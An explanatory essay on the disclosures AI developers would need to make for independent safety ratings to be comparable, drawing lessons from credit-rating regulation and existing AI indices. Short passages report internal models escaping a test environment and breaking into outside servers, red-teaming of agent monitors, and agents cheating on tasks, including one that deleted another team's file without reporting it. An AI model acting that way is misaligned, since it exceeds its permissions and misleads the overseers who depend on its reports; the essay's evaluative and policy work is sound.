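# What AI Developers Would Have to Disclose for Independent Ratings to Be Comparable

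## What an AI rating is and why it depends on disclosure

An AI rating is an independent body's judgement of an AI developer, or of something it has built, graded on a published scale. The body, called the rater, uses the same method for many subjects so that readers can compare them. Insurers, investors, buyers and governments have reasons to want such ratings, since hardly any of them can examine an advanced language model themselves. But much of the information that bears on a developer's safety is held inside the company, and a rater can use it only if the developer discloses it. Two ratings are therefore comparable only to the extent that they are based on comparable information.

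### Ratings, audits and certificates

One existing rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much companies reveal about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against the same 100 indicators. IBM scored highest with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

An audit is an independent check of whether a subject's claims are true or whether the subject meets stated requirements. For example, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels it proposes for how much confidence an audit supports. Such an audit doesn't need a rating scale, because it has to determine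 only whether one company's account of its own models is accurate.

Certification is a pass-or-fail statement that a subject meets a named standard. *Certification*, a glossary entry from the European data-sharing project Gaia-X, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 in treating certification as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has shown the requirements to be met. A note in Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. For example, a shopper who sees the mark of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, on a toaster can tell that the toaster passed, but not how easily.

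Certifiers, auditors and raters need different information. A certifier needs evidence on the clauses of one standard. An auditor needs whatever evidence bears on one subject's claims, and can assess each company separately. A rater needs the same evidence, in the same form, from every subject it rates.

Hypothetical developer A runs its model, A-1, as a chat assistant for the public, while developer B sells access to its model, B-1, to companies that build it into their own products. A's auditor confirms A's claim that it blocks questions about biological weapons, and B's auditor confirms B's claim that it reviews every reported incident within a day. A reader learns almost nothing from these audits about which developer is safer, because nobody tested B's blocking or A's incident reviews.

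*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions on which outside evaluators worked inside an AI developer. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved. Both teams saw far more than outsiders normally see, but nobody could use their findings to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because one team was testing monitors and the other was reconstructing an incident.

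### The information gap and the three recipients

Accounting standards have long addressed a similar problem. The IFRS Foundation, whose board writes these standards for much of the world, says one of their purposes is "reducing the information gap" between people who provide capital and the managers who hold it. In AI, a wide gap separates developers from nearly everyone else. Companies averaged about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and what happens to a model after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

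Brundage and colleagues point out that even when companies publish test results, they rarely give the precise test conditions, and readers cannot know whether the companies softened or withheld bad findings. Developers do not have some of the missing information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) separates upstream information, about how a developer built the model, from downstream information, about what happens in use. The organisation that uses the model often holds the operating logs and complaints, and in many cases no one collects them.

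Publishing everything would close part of the gap, but it would also help attackers. For that reason, developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Each item could therefore go to the public, to a rater bound by confidentiality, or to a regulator. If an item is public, anyone can check and use it, including competitors and attackers. A rater bound by confidentiality can count it towards the grade without publishing it. A regulator may have the power to compel an answer and punish a false one, but may not be allowed to share it.

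Anthropic proposed a version of the confidential route in June 2026. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), quotes the proposal. IVOs are private bodies that a government designates to assess AI. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would read the developer's risk report and system cards without redactions, use its most capable models, and question the developer. They would then publish a review, but could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost, or size.

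The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, already marks which recipients each item is for: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build the model into their own systems. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) to at least two significant figures, while the other recipients get one of eight ranges. If A-1 has 120 billion parameters and B-1 has 480 billion, both fall in the range from 100 to 500 billion, so the other recipients can't tell that B-1 is four times as large.

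The form has no column for independent raters. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, even the AI Office receives its items only when it asks, and signatories are only encouraged to consider publishing. The exact figure a rater needs may well exist in a standard format but be unavailable to them.

When developers decide for themselves who receives a given item of information, they choose different recipients. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety policies by a single method, and the scores for openness about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic, which scored 77%, had committed to sharing summaries with the public, government bodies and its own board. Google DeepMind, which scored 43%, aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed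 a material public risk, but did not commit to publishing. A rater working from public documents would therefore have had a promise of results from Anthropic but not from Google DeepMind.

Comparability depends less on which recipients a developer chooses than on whether the rater is always one of them. A rater can compare developers on an item that one publishes and another gives the rater in confidence, but not if the second developer sends it only to a regulator.

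### What exactly is being rated

A model is a trained network, identified by its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools, filters and settings it is used with. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts a system into use. Developer A is both, since it runs its own chat assistant. If a bank builds a loan adviser on B-1, B is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the loan adviser is the system.

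A grade for a model, a product or a company does not carry over to the others. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a part as if it were the whole. The same weights can become riskier when someone relaxes a filter or switches on a new tool. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm inside a program that chains many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. A company with a well-defended public product may also guard its weights badly, and a thief who steals them can run the model without the product's protections.

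Researchers disagree about which subject of a rating deserves the most attention. Brundage and colleagues favour the company as a whole, because a developer also has internal models and tools that product tests would not reach. Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply only to a defined service in a defined setting, never to a developer or brand in general. For example, one customer might use a model to screen job applicants while another uses the same model to draft emails, and only the screening may need independent evaluation. Both positions seem right about their own subject. A rater can grade companies or services, but a rating of company A as a whole can't be meaningfully compared with a rating of the bank's loan adviser on the same scale.

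### The conditions for comparability

AI ratings are comparable when a difference between two grades reflects a difference between the subjects, rather than in what they disclosed or how it was measured. The IFRS Foundation distinguishes comparability from consistency, which is the use of the same methods for the same items. Consistency helps achieve comparability, which requires that "like things must look alike and different things must look different". Comparable AI ratings therefore need the same type of subject, the same items, the same measurement, the same treatment of gaps and the same date.

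Comparable ratings need to score the same items, as the transparency index shows. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had revised the indicators and added new companies in between. The 18-point fall therefore reflects those changes as well as a change in openness. Some of the decline in openness is certainly real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Revising the indicators may still have been the right decision. Accountants accept a temporary loss of comparability when a new standard makes the information more relevant.

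Differences in measurement can make equally capable models appear to differ. Suppose A-1 and B-1 each solve a certain hacking task in 20% of attempts. A reports the success rate on a single attempt, 20%. B allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so B reports 89%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think B-1 more than four times as capable.

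Missing disclosures distort ratings most when the rater has no rule for handling them. In a ten-item rating, company A might disclose all ten items and meet the standard on seven, while company B discloses only five and meets the standard on all five. If the rater averages only the disclosed items, A gets 70% and B gets 100%. If it counts missing items as failures, B gets 50%. B's true score is between 50% and 100%, so we don't know which company should rank higher. Averaging only the disclosed items is the worst of the available rules because it rewards B for withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should be able to return "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding. A rater has to apply whichever rule it adopts to every company.

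The date matters because these products change often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust models and the software around them. A January figure for A and a June figure for B may differ only because B had five more months of work. A rater needs both companies to describe the versions in service on the same date and to report later changes.

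### From model cards to a disclosure schedule

AI researchers began to standardise documentation in the late 2010s. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers of a dataset would record why they made it, what it contains and how they collected it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, its performance across different groups of people and its known limitations. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) describes how IBM's FactSheets, data cards and system cards later extended this documentation to trustworthiness and deployment risks. "System card" is now the usual name for the report that a leading developer publishes with a new release.

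These formats made documentation normal but left authors largely free to choose what to include. *MetaGAI* (2026), drawing on a 2024 analysis of many model cards, reports that quality varies widely and that sections on evaluation and limitations are often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards from Hugging Face's public model library. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% named unsuitable uses, and only about 20% included anything on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes the same imbalance, with performance over-reported and risk under-reported.

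According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards are PDFs or web pages that software cannot easily read, and most focus on the model and leave out parts of the system such as logging, access controls and limits on use.

A rater can try to standardize disclosures after developers publish them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) checks the latest system cards and published research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI against five indicators of how well people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. It marks each disclosure as full, partial or absent. "Partial" typically means that the developer covered a single domain, put the information in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. These shortcomings are quite different, so two developers with the same mark may have little in common. Better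 scoring would not fix this, because the developers' documents themselves differ.

The alternative is to fix the form before anyone fills it in. A disclosure schedule is a list of items that every rated developer supplies, with the format, the recipient and the check for each. One row, for an item that the EU form also contains, might look like this:

| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check | If there is no figure |
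|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All computation in the final training run and later fine-tuning; abandoned runs excluded | Floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), to two significant figures | Public: nearest power of ten. Rater and regulator: full figure | An auditor compares the figure with the developer's computing records | "Not measured" or "withheld", with the reason |

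The second column is easy to neglect. Suppose that A and B both enter 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but A counted only its final run while B included a year of abandoned runs. The entries match even though A's final run used more compute than B's. This is the fault the accountants warn of, making unlike things look alike. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* currently has this weakness. It sets the unit and precision for training compute, but each developer describes its own method of calculation until the European Commission adopts a common one.

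## What credit raters are given, and how their ratings are checked

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The best-known scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and raters call each step, such as BBB to BBB+, a notch. Raters serve investors who cannot inspect every borrower. Unlike AI raters, credit raters get standard information from the companies they grade and can later check whether the grades were right.

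### What the borrower hands over

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell bonds and hires a rater. It first supplies several years of financial statements, prepared under common accounting rules. The rater can then calculate the same ratios for this manufacturer as for its competitors, such as debt divided by annual earnings. With $600 million of loans and $200 million of earnings, the ratio is 3. If the manufacturer also owes $200 million on leases, the ratio rises to 4 if the common rules count leases as debt and stays at 3 if they don't.

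An outside auditor has already examined the annual statements and given an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The rater relies on that opinion and does not repeat the audit.

The manufacturer may also tell the rater things it has not told the market, such as its budget, its forecasts or a planned takeover. Rule 17g-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires raters to keep written procedures to prevent leaking this information, trading on it, or revealing a rating before publication (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). These procedures sometimes fail. SEC staff (2025) found that independent directors of one large rater had sent nonpublic information from personal email accounts, and that an analyst there had accidentally shown an issuer (the borrower that sells the bonds) a rating decision still under consideration.

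Raters need more detail about securitised debt, including information about the underlying loans, because a lender pools thousands of mortgages or car loans and sells bonds that the borrowers' payments will repay. The SEC's Regulation AB requires issuers of publicly offered bonds backed by these loans to file standardised data on each loan, such as its balance, interest rate and payment status. Issuers and raters may also hire an outside firm to review the loans. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes the form on which that firm must set out what it reviewed, how, and what it found. The rater must publish any such form it receives.

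### What a rater sees if nobody has hired it

The 2019 release also explains Rule 17g-5, which gives other raters access to the same data on securitised debt. The rater that an issuer hires must keep a password-protected list of the deals it is currently rating. The issuer, or the bank arranging the deal, must promise in writing to post everything it gives the hired rater on a second protected site, at the same time. Any other rater registered with the SEC can read both sites if it files a certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rater that opened the files on 50 deals in a year must have rated at least five of them to keep its access, which discourages raters from collecting data without producing ratings.

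In an earlier version of the proposal, the SEC wanted the information to reach others too, including academics, so that they could analyse the bonds independently. The final rule admits only registered raters, and industry groups told the SEC that very few unhired raters had asked issuers for access. This evidence is weaker than a count would be, because the groups represent the issuers that have to maintain the sites and relied on conversations among their own members. But the finding is plausible, because an unhired rater gets the data free but still has to pay its analysts, with no client waiting for the rating.

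Rule 17g-5 doesn't give unhired raters access to the manufacturer's budget, because its access programme doesn't cover ordinary corporate bonds. When a rater grades an issuer that didn't ask for a rating, the EU's credit rating regulation requires the rater to state whether the issuer took part and whether the rater saw the issuer's accounts and internal documents. Under a similar rule, most of today's AI graders would have to include such a statement, since they work mainly from what companies publish.

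### What the rater must publish in return

US rules also standardise what raters disclose with each rating. Rule 17g-7, in eCFR's *§ 240.17g-7 Disclosure requirements*, requires a form with 15 numbered items in a fixed order. The items include the version of the method, the types of data the rater used, who paid, and the expected probability of default. The rater must also name the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved false, and show with examples how each one affects it. The person responsible for the rating must sign a statement that no other business activity influenced it.

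Two of the items deal directly with comparability. In one, the rater reports any limits on its access to documents that would have improved the rating. In the other, it compares the quality of its information about the issuer with the quality of its information about similar issuers. An AI rater could use both items now. If developer A supplied its incident logs and developer B refused, the form for B would record the refusal beside the grade.

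Raters must also publish the history of their ratings, free and in a machine-readable format. They can delay publication by up to 12 months if the issuer paid for the rating and 24 months if it did not. When a rater withdraws a rating, it must say whether the issuer defaulted, the issuer repaid the debt, or there was another reason. Otherwise a rater could withdraw its ratings of struggling issuers just before they defaulted, and its record would not show the defaults.

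These histories matter because US law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, and the SEC staff report leaves users to judge their quality. Staff can check whether a rater followed its own procedures, and in the 2024 examinations they found apparent breaches of the rules at eight of ten raters. One had failed to apply all the relevant methods to a company for about five years. Another had for years left a significant number of ratings out of its published histories, so anyone using those histories to calculate default rates would have had incomplete data.

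### Checking grades against defaults

Credit ratings can be checked because default is a fairly well-defined event. A borrower defaults when it misses a payment, enters bankruptcy, or makes its lenders accept less than it promised. Raters define default differently in borderline cases, but outsiders can usually tell whether one has happened.

In a paper on private ratings, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) of the rater KBRA describe the usual checks. A default study counts how many bonds fail to pay. A transition study tracks how ratings change, for example how many BBB issuers are rated A, BBB or BB a year later. A cohort study groups bonds by when they were issued. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires raters applying for registration to supply performance statistics over short, medium and long periods.

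Suppose a rater gives 1,000 issuers a grade that should mean a 1% chance of default within a year. It should expect about 10 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0031,

or about 0.3 percentage points. In most years the count would fall between 4 and 16. If 25 issuers default, the grade was almost certainly too generous. The rater can also tell neighbouring grades apart. Another 1,000 issuers with a 3% default rate would produce about 30 defaults, and chance alone would rarely create a gap that large.

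Now suppose an AI rater follows nine developers for a year and none of them causes a catastrophe. If each had the same probability p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28.

A year without a catastrophe among nine developers is compatible with an annual risk of up to 28% per developer, though this doesn't mean the risk is anywhere near that high. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 298 developer-years without a catastrophe, or about 33 years for these nine. A catastrophe-free year also can't show whether the rater ranked the developers correctly, because if the rater had put three developers in each of three grades, the upper bound would be 63% for every grade.

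Both calculations assume independence, but failures often share a cause, as when a recession pushes many borrowers into default at once. If every pair of the 1,000 issuers has a default correlation of just 0.01, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 999 × 0.01), about 3.3, and reaches one percentage point. Credit raters can partly make up for this by using records that cover several recessions. AI developers may share training methods, cloud suppliers and software, and there is no comparable record for them. At the extreme, if all nine would fail together or not at all, a year without failures is a single observation and the upper bound is 95%.

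### How credit ratings have failed

The best-known failure concerns mortgage securities before 2008. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis blamed raters for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds (Carrier Management, 2013). GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* partly explains why. Because mortgages had performed well in the past, raters gave high grades to new kinds of bond backed by them, and nobody raised the alarm when lenders became less careful about whom they lent to.

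That was partly because the old data described better loans than the ones going into the new bonds. Defaults also had shared causes, which made the problem worse. The safest bonds in a securitisation lose money only if many borrowers default together, so their grades depended heavily on how far raters expected defaults to coincide. Rule 17g-7 now requires raters to disclose their assumptions about this.

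But the raters also had a reason to be generous, because the companies selling the bonds chose and paid them. The law firm Chapman and Cutler lists this conflict, along with shopping for ratings, among the concerns behind the 2009 changes to Rule 17g-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC had also proposed to stop raters from advising a client on how to get a particular rating and then rating the result. US insurance regulators lost enough confidence in the ratings to start replacing them for mortgage securities. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, began using its own modelling instead in 2009, according to a later NAIC account.

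Issuers can still legally pay the agencies that rate them. The Code of Federal Regulations treats this as a conflict of interest that raters must disclose and manage, and it forbids a rater from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. An AI rater funded only by fees from nine developers could not stay under this limit, because even if all nine paid equally, each would supply about 11% of its revenue. The rater would need other income, for example from investors, insurers or governments.

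The rules have not removed commercial pressure. In the 2024 examinations, SEC staff found that a senior employee involved in sales at one small rater had talked with an analyst about the need to change numerous ratings. The rater then called an unscheduled committee meeting to act on those ratings. Pressure can also come from a borrower's banks. GlobalCapital cites a *Financial Times* report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying raters to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings (BBB- or higher) once the companies list on the stock market. Those ratings would cover the companies' debts, not the safety of their models.

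An issuer shops for ratings when it sounds out several raters and hires the most favourable. This inflates published grades even when every rater is honest. Suppose three raters are right on average, but each makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer publishes only the highest of their three grades, the published grade will be about 0.85 notches too high on average.

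Publishing every grade would reduce the problem. According to GlobalCapital, when SpaceX sold bonds in 2026, Moody's rated it Baa1, S&P BBB+ and Fitch BBB. Baa1 is Moody's equivalent of BBB+, so the three were within one notch, much closer than raters of companies' environmental and social conduct tend to be. Readers could see this because all three grades were public.

### The dispute over private ratings

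Many newer ratings are not public. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) quotes the SEC's definition of a private rating as one that a registered rater gives to the issuer or a limited number of others without publishing it. US life insurers use these ratings for loans that have no public rating. A higher rating lets an insurer hold less capital against a loan, so insurers also benefit from generous ratings. Private ratings grew from 1.5% of life insurers' bond holdings in 2018 to 12.2% in 2025, according to figures that Cox and colleagues cite.

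In 2024 the NAIC compared private ratings with its own valuation office's assessments. Private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, according to *Financial Times* articles that the European rater Scope Ratings (2026) sent to EU regulators. The gap was 3 notches for small raters and 1.9 for large ones. Of 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating in 2023, 80% got a higher rating and 4% a lower one. Insurers had little reason to pay for a new rating unless they expected a better one, so the 80% is better evidence of insurers shopping for higher ratings than of how inflated private ratings are in general.

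After Fitch used the study to question small raters' grades, KBRA, a smaller rival, called it "statistically unsound". The NAIC removed the study from its website in May 2025, saying that the analysis needed clarification. Another small rater, Egan-Jones, drew criticism for issuing more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. It replied that its public ratings were on average within 0.19 notches of a major rater's across the 1,170 issuers both had rated. It also said that fewer of its privately rated borrowers had defaulted than its grades implied. The comparison with the major rater covers only public ratings, so it doesn't settle the dispute over private ones.

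*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, compares what happened to privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The private ones are "twice as likely to impair yet are downgraded less often", as quoted in Institutional Investor. An insurer records an impairment in its accounts when it no longer expects to recover the full value of a bond.

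Cox and colleagues, who work for KBRA and so have a stake in the answer, object that an insurer can record an impairment on a bond that never defaults, and that the study counted a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. They add that the strongest results came from low-grade debt, which makes up only about a tenth of private ratings, and that the data did not identify which rater had issued each grade. These are fair limits on how far the finding generalises, but they don't explain why impairments were twice as common at the same grade. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) also found extra risk in privately rated bonds, using a different method that separates the risk of default from the difficulty of selling a bond. It reports that the life insurers most affected by a proposed change in capital charges drastically increased their use of private ratings afterwards.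 The evidence for some inflation in private ratings is good, though its size is still in dispute.

According to the KBRA research summary, KBRA also maintains that it produces private and public ratings to the same standards and that only the distribution differs. Even if that is true, outsiders can't compare a private grade with other raters' grades or challenge it when it looks wrong. The EU's credit rating regulation excludes private ratings. The EU's markets regulator asked for evidence on them in 2026, according to Scope Ratings' submission. In the US, the NAIC gained the power to flag a rating and pause its use while regulators review it, but KBRA (2026) reports that the start has been delayed from January 2026.

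### Information failures and incentive failures

A rater can get a grade wrong because it lacked good information or because it had a reason to be generous, and the two problems need different remedies. According to articles in Scope Ratings' submission, the lender Tricolor went bankrupt in 2025 amid allegations of fraud, months after KBRA had given some of its bonds a triple-A rating. If the allegations are true and the fraud reached the loan data, better checks on that data might have changed the rating. But better data would not have stopped the sales employee who pressed an analyst for rating changes.

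Rule 17g-5 gave unhired raters access to the data, but they still had little reason to use it. Changing who pays may not be enough either. Egan-Jones says that investors, rather than issuers, pay for most of its ratings. That protects a rater from issuers, but some investors also prefer high grades, such as insurers that want to hold less capital. AI ratings could have the same problem if a good grade lowered a company's insurance premium or qualified its product for government contracts, because buyers would then want high grades too. A disclosure schedule can ensure that an AI rater has the facts, but the rater's funding and independence need separate rules.

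### What carries over to AI

| Feature of credit rating | Position in AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Common accounting rules | Developers often define and measure items in their own way | No. A disclosure schedule would have to supply the definitions |
| An auditor checks the accounts first | A few audits exist, with different scopes | Yes, once developers report the same items |
| Raters see confidential plans | Some evaluators have had access at individual companies | Yes, with stricter security for dangerous details |
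| Unhired raters see the hired rater's data | No general equivalent | Partly. Someone has to fund the extra raters |
| A standard form accompanies each rating | Raters choose what to explain | Yes, immediately |
| Default is a defined outcome | No agreed list of outcomes | No |
| A grade can cover hundreds or thousands of issuers | A handful of leading developers | No |
| Long records remain useful | Models and safeguards can change within weeks | Only for slow-changing subjects, such as company policies |
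| Records cover several recessions | Shared causes of failure, with no long record | No |
| No client may supply 10% of revenue | Nine paying developers would break the limit | Disclosure of payment transfers; the limit needs outside funding |

The missing outcome is the most serious of these differences, but a rater could check its grades against lesser incidents, which are common even though catastrophes are rare. Suppose A-1 causes 400 serious incidents in a year and B-1 causes 300 over the same amount of use. If the incidents are independent, the difference of 100 has a standard error of about √(400 + 300), or 26, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine developers could therefore supply enough data, provided they counted the same things.

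This could go wrong, as the dispute over impairments shows. Credit researchers also used a more frequent event, and KBRA's first objection was that an impairment is a different event from a default. AI incidents have a further problem, because the developer often decides whether something counts as one. If B-1's real total is 600 incidents and B detects only half of them, B-1 will look safer than A-1. Credit downgrades have the same weakness, since the rater being checked also decides when to downgrade, so the rarity of downgrades among privately rated bonds is poor evidence that their grades were right.

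Even a reliable incident count might not predict catastrophes. A chatbot's bad medical advice and the theft of a model's weights have different causes, and a developer could be good at preventing one and careless about the other. Near misses, such as an attempted theft that got past several defences, are probably more informative but rarer. An AI rater could check a grade for everyday reliability against incidents within a year or two, but a grade for catastrophic risk would still depend mainly on judgement about the developer's models and safeguards.

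## What today's AI ratings are based on

Raters of AI developers have nothing like a borrower's audited accounts to work from, so three of the best-known ratings rely mainly on documents that the companies chose to publish. One measures how much the companies disclose, another assesses what they promise in writing, and the third reports what a panel of experts thinks of them. A fourth rating, launched in December 2026, tests the products directly.

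### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. For each indicator, Wan and colleagues decide whether a company has disclosed enough, and the company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies. A company can therefore earn a point by describing a practice that many readers would dislike. In the third edition, from 2025, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. The others cover the model itself and its use after release.

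The researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves. They used AI agents to help with the search and checked every item by hand.

How the researchers collect information affects the scores. In 2023 they used only information that was already public, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from information that companies made public for the first time through these reports, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports again scored considerably higher than the others. Part of the score therefore reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

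The revised indicators account for part of the fall to 40 in 2025. Twelve of them cover how companies acquire training data, one of the least disclosed subjects, and they include more ways of acquiring it than the old list did. But harder indicators alone can't easily explain why companies scored against the same revised list fell by such different amounts: Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

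An insurer can infer from IBM's 95 points that IBM answers questions, but not that its models are safe. The index also cannot show what companies left out. If a company says nothing about its training data, the data may be lawful and carefully filtered, or neither.

### Scoring what companies promise

A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The EU and California now attach legal duties to these documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To satisfy one criterion, a company must state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks.

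Each criterion gets a score between 0% and 100%, in steps of up to 25 points. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already use.

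Small differences between these scores mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but if all 65 criteria had equal weights, scoring one at 50% instead of 25% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so two or three such judgements could reverse their order. Readers can check the judgements because SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

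SaferAI scored promises, which companies may not keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI also didn't judge whether the promised measures would work. A company could earn a good mark for defining a danger threshold and then set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release. SaferAI would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform to judge that.

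### Asking a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and outside benchmarks. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

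Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. A reviewer gives a company one letter grade for each domain and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain and then across the six domains.

Reviewers choose how to weight the evidence, so two who agree about every fact can still give different grades. Suppose a developer tests its models thoroughly but lets no outsider review the tests, and both reviewers score testing 4.0 and outside review 0. A reviewer who gives testing 70% of the weight arrives at 2.8, about a B-, while one who gives it 30% arrives at 1.2, about a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

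Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Anthropic's C+ was the top grade, but 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), so the institute seems to round down. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the tables and as a C+ at one point in the text.

The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so a grader has difficulty telling whether a company does little or just discloses little. The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences, and it left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The list of indicators therefore depends partly on what companies are willing to discuss,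 and a company with poorly secured weights would not get a lower grade for it.

Reviewers also had to interpret missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. A lack of complaints may mean a company treats its staff well, or that staff have no safe way to complain.

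Missing disclosures are especially hard to interpret when comparing companies from different countries. Chinese rules require algorithm filings and security assessments, while US companies more often make voluntary public commitments. A Chinese developer may have documented something for a regulator that a US developer would publish on its website. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, which helps them interpret a missing document but can't substitute for the document itself.

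### Testing the products

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, needs little from developers beyond access to their models. Gray Swan writes its own safety tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

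One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

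The estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval is too wide to rank the model reliably against its closest competitors, though its rate clearly differs from Grok 4.7's.

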